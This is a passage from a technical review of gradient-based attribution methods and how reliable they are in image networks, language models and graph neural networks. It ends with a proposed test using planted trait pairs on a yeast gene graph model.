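Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful because a logit also acts as a rough model of what images in its class look like. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added objective that brought this implicit model closer to the real images. The gradient maps became clearer, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a clear gradient map may show what a class typically looks like better than it shows how the network tells that class from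 others.

### Similar inputs with different explanations

A tiny change to the input can rearrange the scores even when the model, baseline and output stay fixed. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. Each pixel value was moved up or down by 8 at random. The change was hard to see and did not alter the predicted class, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Perturbations designed to change the scores disrupted them more, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

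Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs to produce chosen false explanations from six methods, including gradient × input. They took 100 pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and adjusted the first in each pair to minimize the distance between its explanation map and the second's, plus a penalty for changing the model's output. The maps came to resemble their targets for all six methods. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, no classification changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

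Both groups trace the problem to curvature. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by roughly *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian, and tiny changes to many inputs can add up. For example, a model might apply a curved function to one weighted sum of *n* inputs, with every weight equal to 1/√*n*. Raising every input by 0.01 then raises the sum by 0.01 · √*n*. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, the sum rises by about 3.9. That can be enough to reach a part of the curve with a very different slope.

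Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility to the network's function rather than to the method, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered input. Some of the fragility even reflects the interactions one is searching for, since interactions between inputs also appear in the Hessian.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each ReLU with a SoftPlus curve while computing the explanation. They prove that the largest possible change in a normalized gradient is proportional to β, the sharpness of the curve. A β of about 1 largely restored the original maps, and the method needs only one forward and backward pass. As with Integrated Hessians, the scores then describe a smoothed version of the network.

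Multiplying two scores compounds their errors. If both scores are 30% too high, the product is 69% too high, and if one score changes sign, so does the product. Nobody is attacking the yeast ranking, and adding up millions of deletions would average out random errors, but an error that recurs in every deletion with the same trait would remain.

### Credit for features of other examples

Gradients can also be large in places that matter in other examples but not in the one under study. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) began with a general test. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size, made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked pixels, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked ones should be more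 accurate.

For a small network trained on photographs of house numbers, datasets that kept the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful for training a new network than datasets that kept those with the smallest. For ResNets, a common type of deep image network, the result was reversed on two sets of object photographs when the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. However, the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

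Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determined its class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed square pattern that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square pattern changed almost no predictions, but the gradients highlighted both blocks.

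When the researchers put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. This supports their explanation, feature leakage, in which the gradient highlights the bottom block of one image because other images have their digit there. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting, where the signal appears at random in one of several blocks and other blocks contain only noise. In this setting, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large on every block where the signal could appear and zero on every other block.

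Multiplying by the input helps in some of these cases. If the unused signal positions contain zeros, as in one version of the simplified task, gradient × input gives them a score of zero. The square pattern in BlockMNIST has nonzero pixels, so multiplication would not remove the leaked gradient. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to cause errors, did help. The resulting networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern.

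A graph model scores only the traits that a gene has, so absent traits cannot receive leaked credit. But a gene may have a trait that matters in other genes and makes no difference in this one. If that trait has a leaked score, multiplying it by a genuine score from the gene it is paired with makes the two traits look like an important pair, even though only one of them affects the prediction.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

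In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a better scoring formula could eliminate such errors. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

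Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature moves within a small range around its current value. For instance, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The user sees only the scores and applies any decision rule to them. Call the rule's specificity the lowest probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and its sensitivity the lowest probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

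specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range and that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks do.

An example with one feature shows why. Let *x* = 1 with a baseline of 0, and compare the function 2*x* with a function that rises from 0 to 3 at *x* = ½ and then falls to 2 at *x* = 1. Both change by 2 between the baseline and *x* = 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 2 in both cases. Near *x* = 1, however, 2*x* is rising and the other function is falling. The proof constructs such pairs for any local behaviour and any score.

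Gradient × input is linear in this sense but not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. For the function *uv*, for example, the scores add up to twice the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always shows correctly whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Gradient × input contains the same information whenever the input is nonzero, because dividing the score by the input gives the gradient.

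Questions about removing a feature or about interactions are not local, so the protection does not cover them, as the identical scores for *u* + *v* and *uv* showed. A rule based on the product of two scores uses even less information than one based on the scores themselves.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed examples. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and two other local methods did better on some simple tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance.

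Their solution is to define the question exactly and run the model many times to answer it. Double ablation does this for interactions, which it defines as the four-term difference.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, where complete means that it orders every pair. Suppose two equally accurate models exist, one relying more on feature A and the other on feature B. A ranking that is faithful to each model must reverse the order of A and B when the model changes, so it is not stable. Leaving the two features tied would make the ranking incomplete.

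The yeast graph contains features of this kind because it stores some phenotypes twice, once through a direct link and once through a phenotype node. One trained network might rely mostly on the link and another mostly on the node. The product for every pair containing that link would then vary with chance differences in training.

### First-order estimates in language models

To find which internal components of a language model produce a behaviour, researchers use nearly the same calculation as gradient × input, and they often check it against real interventions. The components can be single neurons or attention heads, which move information between words. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measure how the output changes. This is ablation with the value from the contrasting prompt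 as the baseline.

Attribution patching estimates the same change from a gradient:

estimate = (activation on the contrasting prompt − activation on the original) · gradient

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the calculation takes a single line of code. Like gradient × input, it needs only one backward pass for all components.

In the first systematic comparison, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attribution patching did significantly better than the other fast methods tested, but that two kinds of failure led it to miss important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) summarizes these as cases where the patch moves an activation into a different region of a nonlinear function, or where effects of opposite sign cancel. Kramár and colleagues adjusted the method for both and added a way to bound the chance that important components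 are still missing. A missed component has an estimate near zero, so multiplying estimates to score pairs would hide every pair that includes it.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each model and task, they took the five components with the largest real effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. The tasks were identifying the right person in a sentence with two names, completing a fact, and continuing a range of years with a later year. Their correction adds the second-order Taylor term, ½δᵀ*H*δ, where δ is the change in the component's activation. It can treat the change as one step or divide it into five smaller ones.

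| Model and task | Uncorrected error | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The uncorrected estimates are good in some settings and poor in others. Model size alone does not explain the difference, because the same 8-billion-parameter model has errors of 20% on names and 53% on facts. The correction barely helps on facts. For Pythia on names, the patch is so large that a single second-order step overshoots and doubles the error.

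Most of the error comes from nonlinear functions later in the network, not from the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%. This makes it hard to predict from the form of one layer which scores will be reliable.

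Even so, the uncorrected estimates can work well as a first screen. On the names task, they recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2. The missed head ranked seventh by real effect but 27th by estimate, because attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. If both effects in a pair were underestimated by that much, their product would be about 19 times too small.

Zhang and Wang also divide the second-order term by the original estimate to find unreliable scores before doing any real patching. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had estimates that far off.

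Other repairs change the gradient. One averages it along the path between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients, which helps where the gradient at the original activation is close to zero. Zhang and Wang found this about as accurate as their five-step correction in most comparisons with equal compute, but estimated that treating each head separately would take about 25 days per task on one GPU for models with 8 billion parameters or more. GIM, which adjusts how gradients flow through parts of the network, was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of their 13 tasks. Its designers intended it for connections between components rather than single components, so a repair that suits one purpose may not suit another.

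The most recent approach estimates the errors from a sample of exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that just four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. On a single prompt, many components had errors of the same sign, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts. For a new prompt, they patch a small, representative sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the components they did not patch. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using every patch on the components with the largest estimates.

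The gains were greater for averages over many prompts. When Zhang and colleagues learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts, they cut the error in its average effect on factual completion by 75% to 79%. This is evidence against relying on many examples to cancel errors in a ranking. But the same correction would be easy to apply to the yeast ranking. A researcher could ablate each common trait in a few hundred deletions, compare the results with the trait's gradient × input scores, and correct its average score.

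Estimates that are accurate in one family of models may not be accurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π₀.₅, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the real effects (*r* = 0.089, *p* = 0.49). Nobody has published this comparison for the yeast model. If that model's layers use ReLUs, second-order corrections might add little, because much of the curvature is at bends that the Hessian cannot detect.

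Even accurate estimates of each component's effect would not measure interactions. When a researcher patches components *i* and *j* together, the second-order estimate of the joint effect contains an extra term, δ*ᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢⱼ*δ*ⱼ*, which belongs to neither component alone. This term is the language-model counterpart of Hessian × inputs. Zhang and Wang leave it out because they don't need it to rank single components, and because the number of calculations needed to measure it for every pair grows with the square of the number of components.

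## How gradient attribution performs on graph models with known answers

Gradients in a graph network flow backwards along the links that carried the messages forward. The way the network combines messages from a node's neighbours therefore partly determines whether a trait can get a score.

### Gradients under message passing

Suppose a gene has two traits, A and B, attached by the same type of link. Each trait has a vector of two numbers. The network takes the larger of the two traits' numbers in each dimension, here 5 and 3, and outputs their sum, 8.

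| Trait | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Gradient × input | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Removing A lowers the output by only 1, because B's 4 replaces A's 5. A has the higher score even though removing B changes the output more.

If B's values were 4.9 and 0.9 instead, A would supply both maxima and score 6, while B would score zero despite carrying almost the same information. Removing A would lower the output by 0.2, removing B would not change it, and removing both would lower it by 6. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores, because scaling both vectors by the same factor doesn't change which has the larger value in each position.

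Summing over many deletions does not solve the problem for B in a model like that of Kronström and colleagues, because their network computes the same vector for a gene in every deletion. If a trait supplies none of the maxima at a gene, it receives no gradient through its link to that gene in any of the gene's deletions, which number in the thousands on average.

Traits that the two genes share cause a different problem. Let gene 1 have traits *s* and *t* and gene 2 have only *s*, with both traits equal to 3. If the model adds up each gene's traits and multiplies the two sums, the output is (*s* + *t*) · *s* = 18. The links from *s* and *t* to gene 1 score 9 each, because the two traits contribute equally to gene 1's sum. The link from *s* to gene 2 scores 18. When nodes are scored instead of links, *t* still scores 9 but *s* scores 27, the sum of its two link scores. A ranking based on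 node scores would therefore favour shared traits. If the two link scores had opposite signs, they could cancel and hide a trait that matters to both genes.

The difference between zeroing a node and deleting its link is larger for a node that relays messages. In the salt–phenotype–gene chain, zeroing the phenotype lowers the gene's final number by 4, because the phenotype still passes on what it receives from its neighbours. Deleting its link to the gene stops those messages too, and the number falls by 6.5. Gradient × input gives both drops correctly in this linear example.

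If a model takes the maximum over neighbours, setting a neighbour's value to 0 can change the result even when deleting that neighbour would not. For example, if two neighbours have the values −2 and −3, the maximum is −2. Deleting the second neighbour leaves the maximum at −2, but setting its value to 0 raises the maximum to 0.

### A benchmark built on molecules

To find out how much such problems matter in trained networks, researchers design tasks with explanations known in advance. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, did this mainly with drug-like molecules, whose nodes are atoms and whose links are chemical bonds. The network had to detect a benzene ring in one task and a combination of chemical groups, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl, in three others. A regression task used a formula from chemistry that adds up a fixed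 weight for each type of atom. In three further tasks, the network had to identify a node's role in a small pattern, or motif, attached to an artificial graph.

They trained four kinds of graph network and judged attribution methods by four measures:

- accuracy, or how well the scores separate the planted atoms from the rest;
- consistency, or how little the accuracy varies among the best 10% of 195 model configurations;
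- faithfulness, or whether the accuracy falls when damaged training data make the model worse;
- stability, or whether the accuracy survives small changes to the molecule.

The most accurate methods were integrated gradients and CAM, which multiplies each node's values in the last message-passing layer by the output weights. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM first, integrated gradients second and Grad-CAM third. Gradient × input is not on that list. Attention weights, which some networks use to weight each neighbour's contribution, performed poorly as explanations.

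Gradient × input did badly on faithfulness in the one case shown in detail. Shuffling a growing share of the training labels for the benzene task made the network worse at finding benzene rings. The accuracy of CAM's scores closely followed the network's performance, but the accuracy of gradient × input scores did not.

Reassuringly, scores from untrained networks were no more accurate than random ones, so the structure of the molecules alone did not produce the right answer, unlike the shape of a digit in MNIST, which can. However, the scores became less accurate late in training, even when the network was not overfitting.

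CAM would not work on the yeast model, because it requires a network that pools its node vectors just before the output. Integrated gradients would work, but it had an advantage in this benchmark that it would not have on the yeast model. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added blank molecules to the training data, with every atom and bond marked "unspecified", and labelled them positive or negative at random, so the networks learned to treat this blank baseline as uninformative.

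The fluoride and carbonyl task contains an interaction, since neither group alone makes a molecule positive. But the benchmark scores atoms one at a time, so a method gets a perfect score for highlighting both groups, even if it can't show that one matters only when the other is present.

### Answers the model may not use

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that planted answers can mislead. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) summarises three of the pitfalls. The graph may contain several patterns that are each enough to identify the label, the model may be too weak to have learned the planted one, or the answer may be easy enough to find by random guessing.

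In a popular test, networks must recognise nodes in a "house", a square with a triangular roof. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone predicts some node types nearly as well as the whole house. If a network looks only for the triangle, a faithful method would highlight three of the house's five nodes. A common accuracy measure divides the number of nodes in both the highlighted set and the house by the number in either. It would give the faithful method 3/5, but would give 1 to a method that wrongly highlighted the whole house.

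The molecular tasks are less open to this objection. For each pair of groups, a quarter of the molecules contain both, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second and a quarter neither. A network that detected only carbonyls would classify 75% of the molecules correctly. The networks used to measure accuracy all scored above 95%, so they must have used both groups. They could still have recognised a carbonyl from its oxygen and double bond without using the carbon atom.

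Agarwal and colleagues designed a graph generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid the three pitfalls, and released it in the GraphXAI library. A node's label depends on how many copies of a motif are in its neighbourhood, and the generator records which nodes, links and features belong to the correct explanation. They tested eight methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients but not gradient × input. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs instead of scoring nodes separately, performed best on average.

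Plain gradients had the second-lowest unfaithfulness, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the prediction changes when the model sees only the top-ranked inputs. For individual node features, their unfaithfulness was the lowest, but only 0.001 below that of random explanations. All eight methods had trouble with larger patterns. Unfaithfulness averaged 0.75 when the correct explanation was a house-shaped pattern, and was about 60% lower when it was a triangle.

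### Link gradients and link removal

Researchers can also check link scores against the model itself by removing links and recording how the output changes. Jesse He, Akbar Rafiey and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that if a network sums over neighbours and contains no non-linear functions, the gradient for a link in one layer equals the effect of removing the link from that layer.

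Deleting a link removes it from every layer, and a message may have to cross several links, so the output can contain products of link weights. *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) gives the example 10 · *a* · *b* · *c*, where each letter is 1 if a link exists and 0 if not. Removing any one link reduces this term to zero, so ablation and gradient × input both give each link 10, and the scores sum to 30. GOAt gives each link a third of the term, so the scores sum to 10. In the yeast graph, a message from a chemical to a gene through a phenotype crosses two links, and gradient × input counts its full contribution for each link.

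Jesse He and colleagues also examined GNNExplainer, a widely used method that gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to preserve the model's prediction. They showed that if a link's gradient keeps the same sign at every weight from 0 to 1, GNNExplainer pushes the weight to 1 when the gradient is positive and to 0 when it is negative. In a simple task where the model had to count each node's red and blue neighbours, GNNExplainer's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with those from a rule that kept only the links with positive gradients. On a harder task, predicting the distance to an infected node, the similarity was 0.85. Agreement between GNNExplainer and gradient scores therefore does little to confirm either, because both depend on the same gradients.

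They then reduced link weights from 1 to 0 in small steps and recorded how often the gradient changed sign. Few gradients changed sign in networks that classify single nodes, but almost all did in networks that classify whole graphs. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at a weight of 1, so it is much riskier in networks that classify whole graphs. The proofs do not cover the yeast model, which uses a maximum instead of a sum, but the same experiment would be easy to run on it.

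### Tests on ecological, drug and citation data

Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, came closer to building known interactions into their simulated data. They study how conditions such as temperature affect the number of connections in networks that record which insects visit which plants. They simulated networks in which some features raised connectivity, some lowered it and others were noise. In harder versions, a feature could raise connectivity in one group of nodes and lower it in another, which is an interaction between the feature and the group.

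The table gives their results for gradient × input, averaged over 30 simulations. The AUROC measures how well score size separates real effects from noise. The last three rows are for a simulated field survey in which each volunteer records the insects visiting one plant.

| Simulation | Positive effects with correct sign | Negative effects with correct sign | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect in all nodes | 100% | 1% | 0.98 |
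| Opposite effects in two groups | 47% | 54% | 0.61 |
| Positive, negative or no effect in two groups | 53% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Field survey, opposite effects in two groups | 60% | 19% | 0.94 |
| Field survey, positive, negative or no effect in two groups | 79% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Field survey with 83 plant groups | 61% | 37% | 0.56 |

In the first row, gradient × input found the important features but gave nearly all of them a positive sign, probably because the simulated features average zero. For example, a feature might be 1 at one node and −1 at another, with gradients of −1 and −3. Raising the feature lowers the output at both nodes, yet the scores are −1 and 3, which average +1. When a feature averages zero, its mean score reflects whether the gradient rises with the feature, not whether the feature raises or lowers the output. Plain gradients got every sign right in this simulation. Link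 scores avoid the problem because every existing link has the value 1.

When effects differed between groups, the scores were little better than chance outside the simulated survey. In the survey with two groups, they separated real effects from noise well but gave the wrong sign to more than 80% of the negative effects. These failures may be partly due to the model. In the two-group simulations, the network did not receive the group labels and could infer them only from the pattern of links, so it may not have fully learned the planted interaction. But in the survey with 83 groups, it did receive the labels, and the AUROC was still only 0.56. Integrated gradients did no better, at 0.55.

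Real data have no planted answers, but researchers can check whether methods agree with one another. In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Like the yeast model, these networks compute a vector for each of the two partners, combine the vectors and pass the result through another network. The researchers scored each drug's atoms with gradient × input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, a version of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines.

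For each drug, the overlap between the four methods was the number of atoms that all four ranked in the top half, divided by the number that at least one did. This overlap averaged 0.15 for one family of proteins and 0.16 for another. Four random halves would give about 0.07, so the methods agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

Mahindran and colleagues then compared the atoms that all four methods selected with the three-dimensional structures of 759 drugs bound to kinases, a family of signalling proteins. Of the drug atoms within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket, 76% were in this consensus set. The share fell to 15% at 3 ångströms and 13% at 4, so the high overlap holds only for the closest atoms. They also left out drugs for which the four methods had no atom in common. The result supports the consensus rather than gradient × input alone. It is evidence that the selected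 atoms are plausible, not that the network relied on them, since a network could predict binding well without using the atoms that touch the protein.

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) compares gradient × input with integrated gradients more directly. Its method finds the features that matter for each class by averaging the size of their integrated gradients scores over ten varied examples of that class. To compare the two kinds of score, Sahoo and Mishra kept only the 20 top-ranked features for each class and measured the model's remaining accuracy. Cora and CiteSeer are networks of scientific papers described by their words, and Wisconsin is a network of web pages.

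| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 0.884 | 0.773 |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 0.794 | 0.364 |
| CiteSeer, GraphSAGE | 0.793 | 0.468 |
| Wisconsin, GraphSAGE | 0.578 | 0.436 |

Integrated gradients performed at least as well in all 12 comparisons, including the three with GraphSAGE, the type of message passing used in the yeast model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

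Sahoo and Mishra also planted a shortcut, a feature present in 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of the other nodes. With integrated gradients, GRAFT ranked the shortcut among the top three features in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. But Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting which features are common in the class would have found it too. To show that the scores detect what the model uses, a test would also need a common feature that the model ignores.

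Retraining the networks with different random seeds and data splits changed the rankings considerably. For GraphSAGE, the overlap between two top-20 lists, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both, averaged 0.28 over the 13 datasets. This corresponds to about 9 shared features out of 20. A list of trait pairs could change even more, because a pair stays near the top only if both of its traits keep high scores.

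### A test with planted pairs

None of these graph studies tests whether a method can recover planted pairs of inputs. The molecular tasks contain planted combinations but score single atoms, and the ecological simulations score features within known groups. Greenside and colleagues planted pairs in DNA sequences, and Janizek and colleagues planted them in tables of random features. Pairs could be planted in a graph in the same way.

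A realistic version would keep the yeast graph and its list of deletions but replace the measured fitness values with values computed from a known formula. The formula would give some traits their own effects, add an extra effect for chosen pairs of traits, and include about as much random noise as real growth measurements have. Researchers would then train the same kind of network on these values and rank the trait pairs as before. Keeping the real graph would preserve its shared nodes, duplicate records and very common traits.

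The table shows what each kind of pair needed for the formula contributes when both traits are present. The scores are computed as if the pair were alone in the model.

| Pair | Contribution | Product score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, interacting | 0.1*u* + 0.1*v* + 0.05*uv* | 0.0225 | 0.05 |
| Strong, not interacting | 0.1*u* + 0.1*v* | 0.01 | 0 |
| Weak, interacting | 0.01*u* + 0.01*v* + 0.05*uv* | 0.0036 | 0.05 |
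| Redundant | 0.1(*u* + *v* − *uv*) | 0 | −0.1 |

The test needs the strong pairs that do not interact. Suppose 10 of 100 traits are strong, which makes 45 strong pairs among 4,950, and the formula contains 20 interactions, all between strong traits. A ranking by strength alone would put the 45 strong pairs first, and 44% of them would interact, compared with 0.4% of all pairs. That is 110 times the overall rate, even though the ranking contains no information about which strong traits interact with each other. A fair test compares interacting and non-interacting pairs that are equally strong and occur together equally often. In that test, a ranking by strength would have an AUROC of 0.5.

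Before judging any method, researchers would have to check that the network learned the planted interactions. Checking 1,000 pairs by double ablation, in 100 deletions each, would take 400,000 runs. If a planted pair showed no interaction in the network, a low ranking for that pair would be correct for the model, and the error would have come from training. The formula and the ablation must also use the same scale, either raw growth or its logarithm.

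The test should then compare the product score with interaction maps, Hessian × inputs, and simpler rankings, such as one based only on how often two traits occur together and one from an untrained network. Repeating the test with a sum or mean in place of the maximum would show how many pairs the ranking misses because one trait never supplies the maximum. Scoring nodes in one run and links in another would show how much shared traits distort the ranking.
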